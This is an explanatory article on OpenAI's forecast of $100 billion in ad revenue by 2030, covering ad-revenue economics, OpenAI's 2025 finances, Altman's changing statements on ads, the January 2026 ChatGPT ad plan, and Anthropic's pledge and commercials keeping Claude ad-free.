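# OpenAI's forecast of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030

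## Advertising terms and OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has told investors to expect about $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and about $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026). The company began showing ads in its chatbot, ChatGPT, only in February 2026.

### How internet advertising earns money

A website or app that carries ads sells advertisers either people's attention or a signal of what people want, usually by auction. When someone opens a page or types a search, software compares bids from advertisers who want to reach that sort of person or search, and picks a winner before the page finishes loading. If advertisers pay only for clicks, the software usually ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click, because a $5 bid on an ad that nobody clicks earns the seller nothing.

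CPM (cost per mille) is the price an advertiser pays to have an ad appear one thousand times. CPC (cost per click) is the price each time someone clicks. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up, that a person takes after seeing or clicking the ad, and some advertisers pay only when one happens. Suppose an advertiser pays $2 a click and one showing in a hundred leads to a click. A thousand showings then bring ten clicks and $20, so a CPC of $2 earns the seller as much as a CPM of $20. If one in twenty people who click goes on to buy, the advertiser pays $40 for each sale. Buying the ads is worthwhile only if the advertiser makes more than $40 on a sale before advertising costs, and the more it makes, the more it can bid. The advertiser bears the risk of an ineffective ad under CPM, while the seller bears it when the advertiser pays only for conversions.

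Search ads and social media ads make money differently. Someone who types "emergency plumber" into Google is asking for a plumber, and plumbers will pay a good deal to appear beside the results. People scrolling through Instagram haven't said what they want, so Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, infers their likely interests from what they look at, follow and buy, and sells advertisers the chance to interrupt their scrolling. Search ads mostly catch demand that already exists, so they are limited by how often people search for things that somebody sells. Social ads can create demand, and the hours people spend scrolling limit how many can be shown.

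A chatbot looks more like the search engine. Axios reports that chatbot ads could be unusually lucrative because users often state their goals outright, but many of those goals don't involve buying anything. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that people use ChatGPT to untangle homework, plan trips, manage budgets, make sense of health symptoms and redraft emails. Trips involve booking hotels and flights, but homework requires few purchases, and many people would be uneasy about an ad beside a question about symptoms. Friar makes a narrower case for advertising, arguing that relevant options have value when people are close to a decision.

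Analysts sometimes calculate revenue per query, which is advertising revenue divided by the number of questions or searches that users enter. More often they use revenue per user, which normally means a year's advertising revenue divided by the number of advertisable users, the people a company can show ads to. OpenAI reports weekly users, the people who use a product at least once in a given week. Its advertisable users are a smaller group that excludes people on ad-free paid plans, minors, and people in countries where OpenAI sells no ads. ChatGPT carries ads on its Free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. If a company earns $1 billion a year from ads and has 900 million weekly users, of whom 400 million are advertisable, it makes $2.50 per advertisable user but only $1.11 per weekly user. Comparing one company's figure per advertisable user with another's per weekly user can therefore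 make the first look more than twice as high when the two companies earn the same.

A self-serve platform is a website where businesses buy and manage ads themselves, without a sales team or an agency, so it can serve advertisers too small for a salesperson to call. Standalone chatbot advertising is the market research firm Emarketer's category for ads inside chatbot products, not ads beside the AI summaries in ordinary search results.

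### Run rate and calendar-year revenue

Many of the revenue figures cited for OpenAI are run rates. A run rate, or annualized revenue, is revenue from a short period scaled up to twelve months. In its March 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its ads pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. This means the pilot was earning about $8.3 million a month, not that it had already earned $100 million. The yearly figures in the forecast are instead calendar-year revenue, which is what a company earns between 1 January and 31 December.

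A fast-growing company's annualized revenue can be much higher than its revenue for the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, which cites the technology news site The Information. Its revenue for the whole of 2025 was $13.07 billion. Both figures can be right because the annualized figure is based on the pace in December, while the full-year total includes a much weaker January.

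OpenAI's announcement uses the abbreviation ARR, for annual recurring revenue, a term from subscription software. The term makes some sense for subscriptions because most customers who pay in December will still be paying in January. Advertisers can stop on any day, and many spend more before Christmas than after it, so an advertising run rate predicts the following year's revenue less reliably than a subscription run rate of the same size. A run rate also depends on the length of the period that is scaled up to a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, notes that companies may use a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to comment on how it calculates its own rate.

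### What OpenAI earned and spent in 2025

Before it sold ads, OpenAI sold access to its models. Friar describes three sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, workplace subscriptions with charges that rise with use, and a platform business in which developers pay by usage to build the models into their own software through an API (application programming interface). In early 2026, about 60% of revenue came from consumers and 40% from business customers, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*.

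The best figures for 2025 are leaked numbers from OpenAI's audited accounts. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron published them in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them independently. The table takes its figures from Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
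| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs and expenses | 12.48 | 34.00 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, and research and development alone cost more than its total revenue. The eightfold rise in Zitron's headline is in the net loss, which is a poor measure of the business. It includes a $41.55 billion charge from changes in the estimated value of investors' convertible interests and warrants, in the year OpenAI converted to a for-profit company. The charge used no cash. It changes how the owners will divide any profits, as Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) of the research group Epoch AI point out in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, and has no bearing on whether the products make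 money. The operating loss, which excludes the charge, is still very large, but its trend is less alarming because it grew about 2.4 times while revenue grew 3.5 times.

OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in cash in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, another article that relays reporting by The Information. Part of the difference between $8 billion and $20.92 billion is pay in shares, which counts as an expense but uses no cash. Sevilla and colleagues put it at $6 billion for the year. The published extracts do not explain the remaining difference of roughly $7 billion.

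### Why free users cost money

A chatbot has to compute each answer afresh, word by word, on expensive chips, a process engineers call inference. Every question therefore costs money, whoever asks it, whereas Facebook can show an old post to one more person for almost nothing. Even high-priced subscriptions can lose money as a result. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, because "people use it much more than we expected".

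The great majority of ChatGPT users are on the free plan and pay nothing. In March 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers. Working from The Information's reporting, Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on inference for paying users and about $4 billion for free users. Rolfes (2026) gives a lower estimate for free users, about $2.9 billion, in *An Eye on OpenAI*, an analyst note from the data company PitchBook. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 400 million to around 900 million in the year to February 2026, so on either estimate the average free user cost OpenAI somewhere between $3 and $7 a year in computing, though heavy users cost far more than occasional ones.

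The free plan also explains why two reported profit margins for OpenAI differ so much. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) reports that the company's "compute margin" had reached 70% by October 2025, while The Decoder reports a gross margin of 33% for the same year. The compute margin subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. Subtracting that cost, $4.5 billion, from revenue of $13.1 billion leaves a margin of 66%, close to Bergen's figure. A margin of 33% implies running costs of about $8.8 billion, and most of the extra $4.3 billion comes from the free plan. On these numbers, OpenAI's paid products were a decent software business, but the free plan used up about half of their margin.

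It is less clear where OpenAI's accounts record the cost of free users' inference. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI books it under sales and marketing because the free plan is the company's main advertisement for itself. Sales and marketing expenses, at $5.73 billion, are large enough to include it. But Microsoft, which received $17.2 billion from OpenAI in 2025, charged only $527 million under that heading, according to Zitron. Either other suppliers ran most of the free traffic or OpenAI books much of the cost elsewhere.

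Advertising is the obvious way to recover some of this money without charging people who will not subscribe. How much it helps depends on which costs are counted against it. Rolfes expects advertising to have a margin similar to, or below, the company's overall 33%, which is reasonable if ad revenue has to cover the computing for free users. But OpenAI was already paying for that computing before it sold ads. Placing an ad beside an answer that ChatGPT would have given anyway adds little to the computing bill, so most of the early revenue should narrow the loss. This argument is weaker for revenue closer to 2030, because growth then depends on many new free users, and OpenAI would have to pay for the computing behind every question they ask.

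### Leaks and investor presentations

Companies listed on an American exchange must publish accounts every quarter, but OpenAI is privately held. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) notes that the company had never released audited accounts to the public when Zitron's figures appeared. Outsiders therefore piece its finances together from what it chooses to publish and what reporters learn. Friar's essay, for example, gives three years of run rates but no costs. Reporters sometimes see documents, but often they have only a person's description of one. Axios got the advertising forecast from a single source familiar with the presentations, and Fortune (2026) got the forecast that OpenAI's total revenue would exceed $280 billion in 2030 from "a person familiar with the matter".

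Even genuine leaked figures are easy to misread, because they rarely come with definitions. Papers that OpenAI showed investors in summer 2025, later obtained by the Wall Street Journal, forecast a loss of $9 billion for the year, on about $22 billion of spending and $13 billion of sales (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). These may be cash figures, since $9 billion is also the cash burn that OpenAI was forecasting for 2025 at about that time, according to a table that The Decoder reproduces from The Information. If so, the proper comparison is with the $8 billion that OpenAI actually burned, slightly less than it had forecast. If not, the spending forecast should be compared with the audited costs of $34 billion, which were far higher. Outsiders can't be sure which reading is right. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the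 most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was inclined to reserve judgement even on the audited figures until OpenAI published its own.

Companies use investor presentations to raise money, and the forecasts in them show what the business could become if management's assumptions hold. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round on 31 March 2026, with more than two dozen named backers and some individual investors who came in through banks, so many people had reason to ask for its projections. Axios interprets the advertising figures as part of an effort to convince investors that OpenAI has several sources of revenue that can grow along with its spending on computing. This gives OpenAI a reason to be optimistic in its forecasts, but missing its targets can make it harder to keep raising money. Forlini reports that in late 2026, with revenue below internal expectations, OpenAI was struggling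 to complete a further $20 billion round.

OpenAI's forecasting record is mixed. It beat its 2025 revenue forecast by $100 million, according to The Decoder, but its cash forecasts have worsened sharply. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $11 billion in 2028. It raised that figure to $47 billion by the third quarter of 2025 and to $85 billion by early 2026. Yet its expected surplus for 2030 barely changed over the same three forecasts, going from about $41 billion to $39 billion, which is a reason for caution about any figure OpenAI gives for 2030.

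Better numbers may come when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which Forlini expects in 2027. The company has already sent US regulators a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document that a firm must make public before a listing. OpenAI wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." However, Rolfes thinks the public version will probably give total revenue without separating advertising from the rest.

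## How OpenAI came to sell advertising, 2022 to January 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was a research laboratory that did not expect to run a mass consumer business. Altman said in March 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, that he had not thought he was signing up for "a big consumer Internet company". OpenAI ran no ads for more than three years, and during that time the public learned about its intentions mostly from Altman's interviews.

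### The "last resort" remark

Altman never ruled out ads. In May 2023, when he testified about AI before a Senate subcommittee, Senator Cory Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever "do ads or something like that". "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He said he liked subscriptions, but there might be people OpenAI wanted to serve for whom "there's no other model that works". OpenAI made much the same argument when it announced ads in 2026. Altman also told the senators that, because OpenAI did not rely on advertising, it did not need to get people to "use it more and more", Digiday reported.

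By March 2024 Altman sounded more hostile. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he hated ads "as an aesthetic choice", and called advertising "a momentary industry" that the early internet had needed. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he liked that people paid for ChatGPT and knew advertisers had not influenced the answers. He could easily imagine a bad future in which a chatbot answered questions by recommending products or holiday destinations. But he was sure that some form of ad would make sense for a chatbot. When Fridman asked about money, Altman said he thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads.

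Altman made the "last resort" remark in a talk at Harvard's Memorial Church on 1 May 2024. Patrick Chung of the venture capital firm Xfund, who had invested in Altman's first company, interviewed him in front of more than a thousand students, according to Harvard Magazine (2024). According to SmarterX's *Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads.' Now They're Coming to ChatGPT*, Altman disclosed "a personal bias that I hate ads" when asked whether OpenAI would ever consider an ad-supported model. He argued that ads set users' interests against those of the company serving them, and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". He then said, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us."

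According to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026), his alternative was to charge people who could afford ChatGPT and use their money to keep it free for those who couldn't. Tubefilter dates the talk to October 2024, but Harvard Magazine and the event listing, Start Here's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University*, both date it to 1 May that year. OpenAI announced ads about twenty months after he called them a "last resort".

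### Softening, December 2024 to October 2025

The first public sign of a change came from Friar, the finance chief, in December 2024. She told the Financial Times that OpenAI was considering ads, then clarified that it had "no active plans" for them, according to *For whose sake*, a New York Times opinion piece reprinted by DT Next. *It Sounds an Awful Lot Like OpenAI Is Adding Ads to ChatGPT*, by Al-Sibai, reports that the Financial Times also found that OpenAI was hiring advertising staff from its big technology rivals. The hiring is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than Friar's clarification.

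In the March 2025 interview, Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, told Altman that a company hoping to serve billions of people would need advertising and that OpenAI was "already late". He argued that most people won't pay for software that makes them more productive, even when it is worth the money, but advertisers will pay on their behalf. He also argued that users tell ChatGPT so much about what they want that even crude ads would reach the right people. Altman replied that he hoped not to need ads but was "not opposed". He was more interested in charging a lot for an automated software engineer than in earning "some number of dimes" from ads. He preferred an affiliate fee of perhaps 2% when someone bought a product they had found through ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, as long as OpenAI never took money to change a product's placement. "Maybe there's a tasteful way we can do ads,"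 he added, "but I don't know."

In April 2025, about a month after Altman said he hoped to avoid ads, The Information reported on forecasts that OpenAI had shared with current and potential investors. OpenAI expected $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 and nearly $25 billion in 2029, out of total revenue of $125 billion that year, according to MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads*. Its financial plan therefore already depended on earning large sums from people who paid nothing. OpenAI did not define the new products behind these figures, but executives had considered both ads and affiliate fees, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029*.

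Later in 2025 Fidji Simo joined OpenAI as chief executive of applications, in charge of its products. She had worked on advertising at Facebook and at the grocery delivery company Instacart, and many people took her appointment to mean that she would do the same at OpenAI, according to Kim (2026), in *Of course they’re putting ads in AI*. Barchart reported that Altman said in a June podcast that changing the chatbot's answers in favour of whoever paid most would be "a trust-destroying moment", but that ads in a sidebar or footer could be acceptable.

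Before it sold advertising, OpenAI tried shopping. By October it had launched Instant Checkout, which lets people buy from a merchant without leaving ChatGPT. That month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman told Thompson that he had regarded internet advertising as "sort of like a tax" until Instagram's ads showed him things he wanted and would never have found otherwise. He believed OpenAI could probably make an ad product that was good for users, though he didn't yet know what it would be. He also agreed that commissions were "a clear win".

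The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that commissions would bring in much. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded on 17 October, he argued that people could find the best hotel with OpenAI's model and then have a cheaper AI agent book it, so OpenAI could charge no more than the cheapest agent. Altman accepted that margins on such services would fall sharply, and said hotel booking was certainly not the way to make money from the world's smartest model. Cowen's objection has less force against ads, because an advertiser can pay for a showing or a click wherever the customer eventually books. Neither man said so, but this is a good reason for a company in OpenAI's position to prefer ads to commissions.

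Altman expected OpenAI to try ads "at some point" but did not think they were its biggest revenue opportunity. He also said that Google's search ads depend on Google doing badly, because nobody would need to buy a place above the results if the results already gave the best answer. The same reasoning applies to ads below ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT has already named the best hotel, for example, a rival hotel that advertises there is paying to draw the user away from it.

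### The $110 billion forecast for users who don't pay

OpenAI also told investors that it expected a total of $110 billion in revenue through 2030 from users who do not pay. The Information, recalling the forecast in January 2026, wrote that the figure "presumably" included shopping revenue as well as ads.

The earlier $110 billion forecast is a total for several years ending in 2030 and probably includes commissions, while the later $100 billion forecast is for advertising revenue in 2030 alone. The five yearly figures in the later forecast, which dates from April 2026 and was reported by Axios, add up to about $191.5 billion.

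| When reported | What it covers | 2026 | 2029 | Total through 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Free users, method undefined | $1 billion | Nearly $25 billion | Not reported |
| By January 2026 | Non-paying users, probably ads and shopping | Not reported | Not reported | $110 billion |
| April 2026 | Ads only | $2.5 billion | $53 billion | $191.5 billion |

Within a year, OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2029 more than doubled, even though the later figure covers only ads. User growth can't explain much of the increase. In November 2025 OpenAI was projecting 2.6 billion weekly users for 2030, and the April 2026 forecast assumes 2.75 billion, only 6% more. Unless the leaked figures rest on unreported assumptions, most of the rise must come from OpenAI expecting to earn more per user.

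Altman had proposed at Harvard that subscriptions pay for everyone else's use, and the November projection also shows why OpenAI could not rely on that. In July 2025 about 35 million people, roughly 5% of weekly users, paid for the Plus or Pro plan. OpenAI expected 8.5% to subscribe by 2030, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). Even if it hit that target, nearly 2.4 billion people would use ChatGPT without paying. OpenAI expected shopping and advertising to bring in about a fifth of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*. By contrast, $100 billion from ads would be roughly a third of the total revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2030 in early 2026.

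### "Code red" and the December delay

On 1 December 2025, Mathur reported leaks suggesting that ads were coming to ChatGPT (*Leaks suggests ads are coming to ChatGPT*, 2025). The next day, according to PPC Land, OpenAI declared a "code red" and directed its staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Competition had increased, particularly from Google (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI announced the ads about six weeks after the code red, so any delay the code red caused was short, although PPC Land describes a "monthslong delay".

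Some work on ads continued. During December OpenAI denied reports from people who believed they had already seen ads in ChatGPT, according to Arena's *How Sam Altman learned to stop worrying and love advertising*. On 24 December The Information reported that OpenAI was exploring ad formats, and that one favoured idea was to build ads into ChatGPT's responses. The plans were at an early stage, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI explores ways to make money from ChatGPT with conversational ads* (2025). Depending on the details, ads inside responses could have come close to the practice that Altman had called trust-destroying in June. When Simo announced the ads three weeks later, she called the independence of ChatGPT's answers OpenAI's most important principle.

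### The announcement of 16 January 2026

Simo set out the plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI would begin testing ads "in the coming weeks" with logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. The Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would carry no ads. Go, which OpenAI had first tried in India in August 2025, became available in the US on the day of the announcement at $8 a month.

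Ads would appear at the bottom of an answer when a sponsored product or service was relevant to the current conversation. OpenAI would label them and keep them apart from the answer, and users could dismiss an ad or find out why they were seeing it. In one mock-up, an ad for hot sauce follows recipes for a Mexican dinner party. In another, a user who has asked about travelling to Santa Fe sees an ad for desert cottages and can open a chat to ask about them. OpenAI said this second format might come soon.

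OpenAI excluded users from advertising if they said they were under 18 or if it predicted that they were. It also barred ads from appearing near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". It introduced these exclusions with the words "during our test" and did not include them among its lasting principles, so they may not apply after the test. OpenAI gave examples of sensitive topics but no full list, and it did not define "near". It is therefore unclear whether an ad could appear beside a question about running shoes for someone with a bad knee.

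The five principles vary a good deal in how much they commit OpenAI to.

Under its principle of "mission alignment", OpenAI promises to pursue advertising only to support its mission and wider access to AI. The principle describes a motive, and it is hard to think of an ad that it would forbid, since almost any ad revenue could help pay for free access.

OpenAI's firmest commitment is answer independence. The company promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and are always separate and clearly labelled. This rules out paying for a higher place in a list of recommendations or placing a sponsored product in the text of an answer. OpenAI can still use the answer to choose the ad, which is how the system is meant to work. An ad can also still change what a user decides after reading an unbiased answer, which is what advertisers pay for. OpenAI did not name an outside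 body to check whether the answers stay independent.

OpenAI will keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. But it can still use conversations to choose ads, and advertisers have little need for the data if OpenAI does the matching. They would receive only aggregate measures of performance, according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model*. A click can still reveal something about a conversation. For example, a wedding venue can guess what a visitor who clicked its ad was discussing with ChatGPT.

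**Choice and control.** Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads. Turning off personalisation does not turn off ads, and OpenAI did not specify whether matching an ad to the current conversation counts as personalisation. OpenAI also promised always to offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. A single ad-free plan at any price would meet this promise. As the DeepLearning.AI article *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out, this leaves OpenAI room to put ads on other paid plans. When the test began, Free and Go users could also opt out of ads by accepting fewer free messages a day.

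**Long-term value.** OpenAI says it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. That should stop it from tuning the product to prolong conversations, but it could still pursue more users, more frequent visits or more ads per conversation. Ad revenue rises with use, so OpenAI now has the incentive to increase use that Altman told the Senate it lacked. OpenAI gave no test for whether it puts trust before revenue, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had kept that promise.

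### Wider access or financial need

OpenAI argues that ads let people use good AI without paying for it. Simo wrote that access to AI would determine whether it "expands opportunity or reinforces the same divides". Five days later at Davos, Friar said that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity and not only "humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Altman said more bluntly that people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay, as Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI* reported. The argument has some merit, because a free service that earns money from its users is less likely to be withdrawn or cut back than one that loses money on every user.

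Critics thought OpenAI turned to advertising because it needed the money. *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (Olson, 2026) argues that taking up a "last resort" so soon was a sign of financial pressure after the cash burn of 2025. Altman had also said that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly on data centres. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a direct competitor, said at Davos that the move seemed early and that perhaps OpenAI needed the revenue.

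The two explanations are compatible, since free access is one of the things OpenAI needs money for. But the access argument doesn't fully explain the ads, because Go subscribers see them even though they pay, and OpenAI promised no particular increase in what free users would get. Financial need doesn't fully explain them either, because ads would offset little of the loss projected for 2026. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads that year. Internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion, according to NYU Stern.

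The timing also counts against the idea of a sudden emergency. OpenAI had been telling investors since at least April 2025 that free users would start to bring in money in 2026, and ads arrived on that schedule. Ads could immediately strengthen OpenAI's case to investors. The Information noted that the announcement gave the company something positive to tell them while it was trying to raise as much as $100 billion, after months of talk about Google catching up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) connects the decision to a possible stock market listing. OpenAI described its subscription and business sales as "already strong" on the day it announced the ads. If that was true, ads were a way to grow faster than subscriptions alone would allow, rather than a last resort in the sense Altman had given the phrase at Harvard.

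The US test began on 9 February 2026. By then Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

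## Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads, February 2026

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic after falling out with OpenAI over safety, commercialisation and Altman's leadership. On 4 February 2026, five days before the ChatGPT test began, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of Claude and released commercials mocking chatbots that carry ads. Altman replied the same evening.

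### What Anthropic promised

*Claude is a space to think* promises that users will not see sponsored links next to their conversations, that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses, and that responses will not include third-party product placements users did not ask for. The promise covers Anthropic's free plan, whereas OpenAI promised to keep ads off only its more expensive plans. OpenAI had also promised that advertisers would not influence answers, so the two companies disagree mainly about whether a labelled ad, set apart from the answer, is acceptable.

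Anthropic still wants Claude to help people shop. Claude can research running shoes, compare mortgage rates or recommend a restaurant, and Anthropic hopes it will increasingly handle whole purchases and bookings, provided the user starts the transaction, not an advertiser. Anthropic does not mention commissions. A shop that paid Anthropic a share of each sale would not be buying a sponsored link, but Anthropic would earn more from some recommendations than from others. Anthropic writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" and that it would like to keep it that way. A commission would be hard to reconcile with this aim, though none of the three exclusions clearly forbids one.

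Anthropic's first reason is that people tell chatbots more than they would type into a search engine. The company analysed conversations with Claude and found that an "appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, though it gives no percentage. It argues that if a user mentioned trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depended on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that researchers do not yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so training a model under commercial pressure could have unpredictable results.

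These arguments work best against ads that shape the answer, which OpenAI had ruled out. Anthropic separately argues that even ads that merely appear nearby would give it a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's plan, but Anthropic has the same incentive, since much of its revenue comes from metered usage and grows when customers use its models more. Metered customers, however, get a bill that reminds them to consider whether the work was worth the money, which users of a free chatbot don't.

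Anthropic accepts that more transparent or opt-in advertising might avoid some of these problems, but its last argument is that ad businesses have historically tended to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

The promise is not permanent. Anthropic writes, "Should we need to revisit this approach, we'll be transparent about our reasons," which commits it only to explaining a change. The sentence ends a paragraph about free access and cheaper subscriptions, so the cost of serving people who pay little or nothing may be the most likely reason for a change. Anthropic also acknowledges that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions", though it was much less generous to them in its commercials.

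### The Super Bowl commercials

The advertising agency Mother made four commercials, titled "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". In each one, an actor plays a chatbot with a stilted, overly warm manner that gives advice and then tries to sell something. Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad* describes the two that ran around the game on 8 February. In the 60-second version, shown before kick-off, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother. He gets sensible ideas and then a pitch for a site where young men can date older women. In the 30-second version, shown during the game, a man doing pull-ups wants a six-pack quickly, and the chatbot recommends insoles that will make him look taller. Both close with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

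The AI companies' Super Bowl spots cost $8 million, according to the Wisconsin School of Business (2026). Anthropic saw no contradiction in buying them, since it objects to ads in conversations with Claude, not to advertising in general. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the marketing professor Scott Galloway called the campaign a "seminal moment" in the contest between AI companies.

In a 440-word reply on X, Altman said the commercials were funny but called them "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out exactly the behaviour they showed, and that "we would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them", as PPC Land reported. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Good Morning America* that the commercial was not about OpenAI or "any other company other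 than us". That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks earlier and a commercial about Anthropic alone would not need a chatbot that sells insoles.

Altman was right about the format, and a viewer who knew of ChatGPT's ads only from the Super Bowl would have been misled. The commercials put the sales pitch inside the answer, with no label and no change of voice, whereas OpenAI had promised labelled ads below it. An ad for insoles would also have failed the company's relevance rule, because insoles don't help a man build stomach muscles. OpenAI's ad test excluded conversations about mental health, which might have ruled out ads in the one about a man's mother.

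The commercials are fairer as a warning about where chatbot advertising could lead. The Information reported in December that OpenAI was considering ads inside ChatGPT's responses. The January announcement also included a format in which users could ask about an advertiser's product in a chat, and a chatbot that answers on an advertiser's behalf is fairly close to the actor with the insoles. But users would have to open that chat deliberately and would know who was paying for it. Anthropic made the same warning in its written statement without misrepresenting the plan.

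### Whether free access needs ads

Altman's second argument was about who gets to use AI. He wrote that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," while OpenAI felt strongly that it needed to reach billions of people who can't pay for subscriptions. He claimed that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the United States.

The remark about rich people is mostly wrong. Claude has a free plan, and businesses bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. OpenAI also sells a $200-a-month plan, and Altman partly acknowledged the point when he wrote that OpenAI served rich people too. The comparison with Texas is more damaging. Anthropic's statement gives no number of free users, and the efforts it lists to widen access (training for educators in more than 60 countries, national education pilots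 and discounts for non-profits) are small beside ChatGPT's audience. Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst, told MediaPost that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

When Altman wrote his reply, he had good reason to doubt that Anthropic could match ChatGPT's free service without another source of money. Estimates of what OpenAI spent on computing for free users in 2025 range from about $2.9 billion to $4 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.585 billion, so serving an audience like ChatGPT's would have used up most of it. Still, Claude's smaller audience does not show that a company needs ads to serve a large one.

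Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that pace, $4 billion a year would be about 6% of revenue. The comparison is rough, because newer models may cost more to run and people may use them more heavily than they did in 2025. Anthropic was also short of computing power. It spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the quarter, which turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Chips that answer free users' questions can't serve paying customers at the same time, so a huge free plan would cost Anthropic more than the computing bill.

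A company with enough other income can therefore offer a free chatbot without ads, but Anthropic has less reason than OpenAI to give one away. Ads make each additional free user immediately valuable to the company. Without ads, free users are valuable only if some later subscribe or bring Claude into their workplace, and many of the people Altman had in mind will do neither. His argument is therefore stronger as a claim about incentives than about what a company can afford.

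### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher worried about the incentives, resigned on 9 February, the day the test began. Hitzig had spent two years working on safety policies and on how OpenAI built and priced its models. Hitzig explained the decision in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

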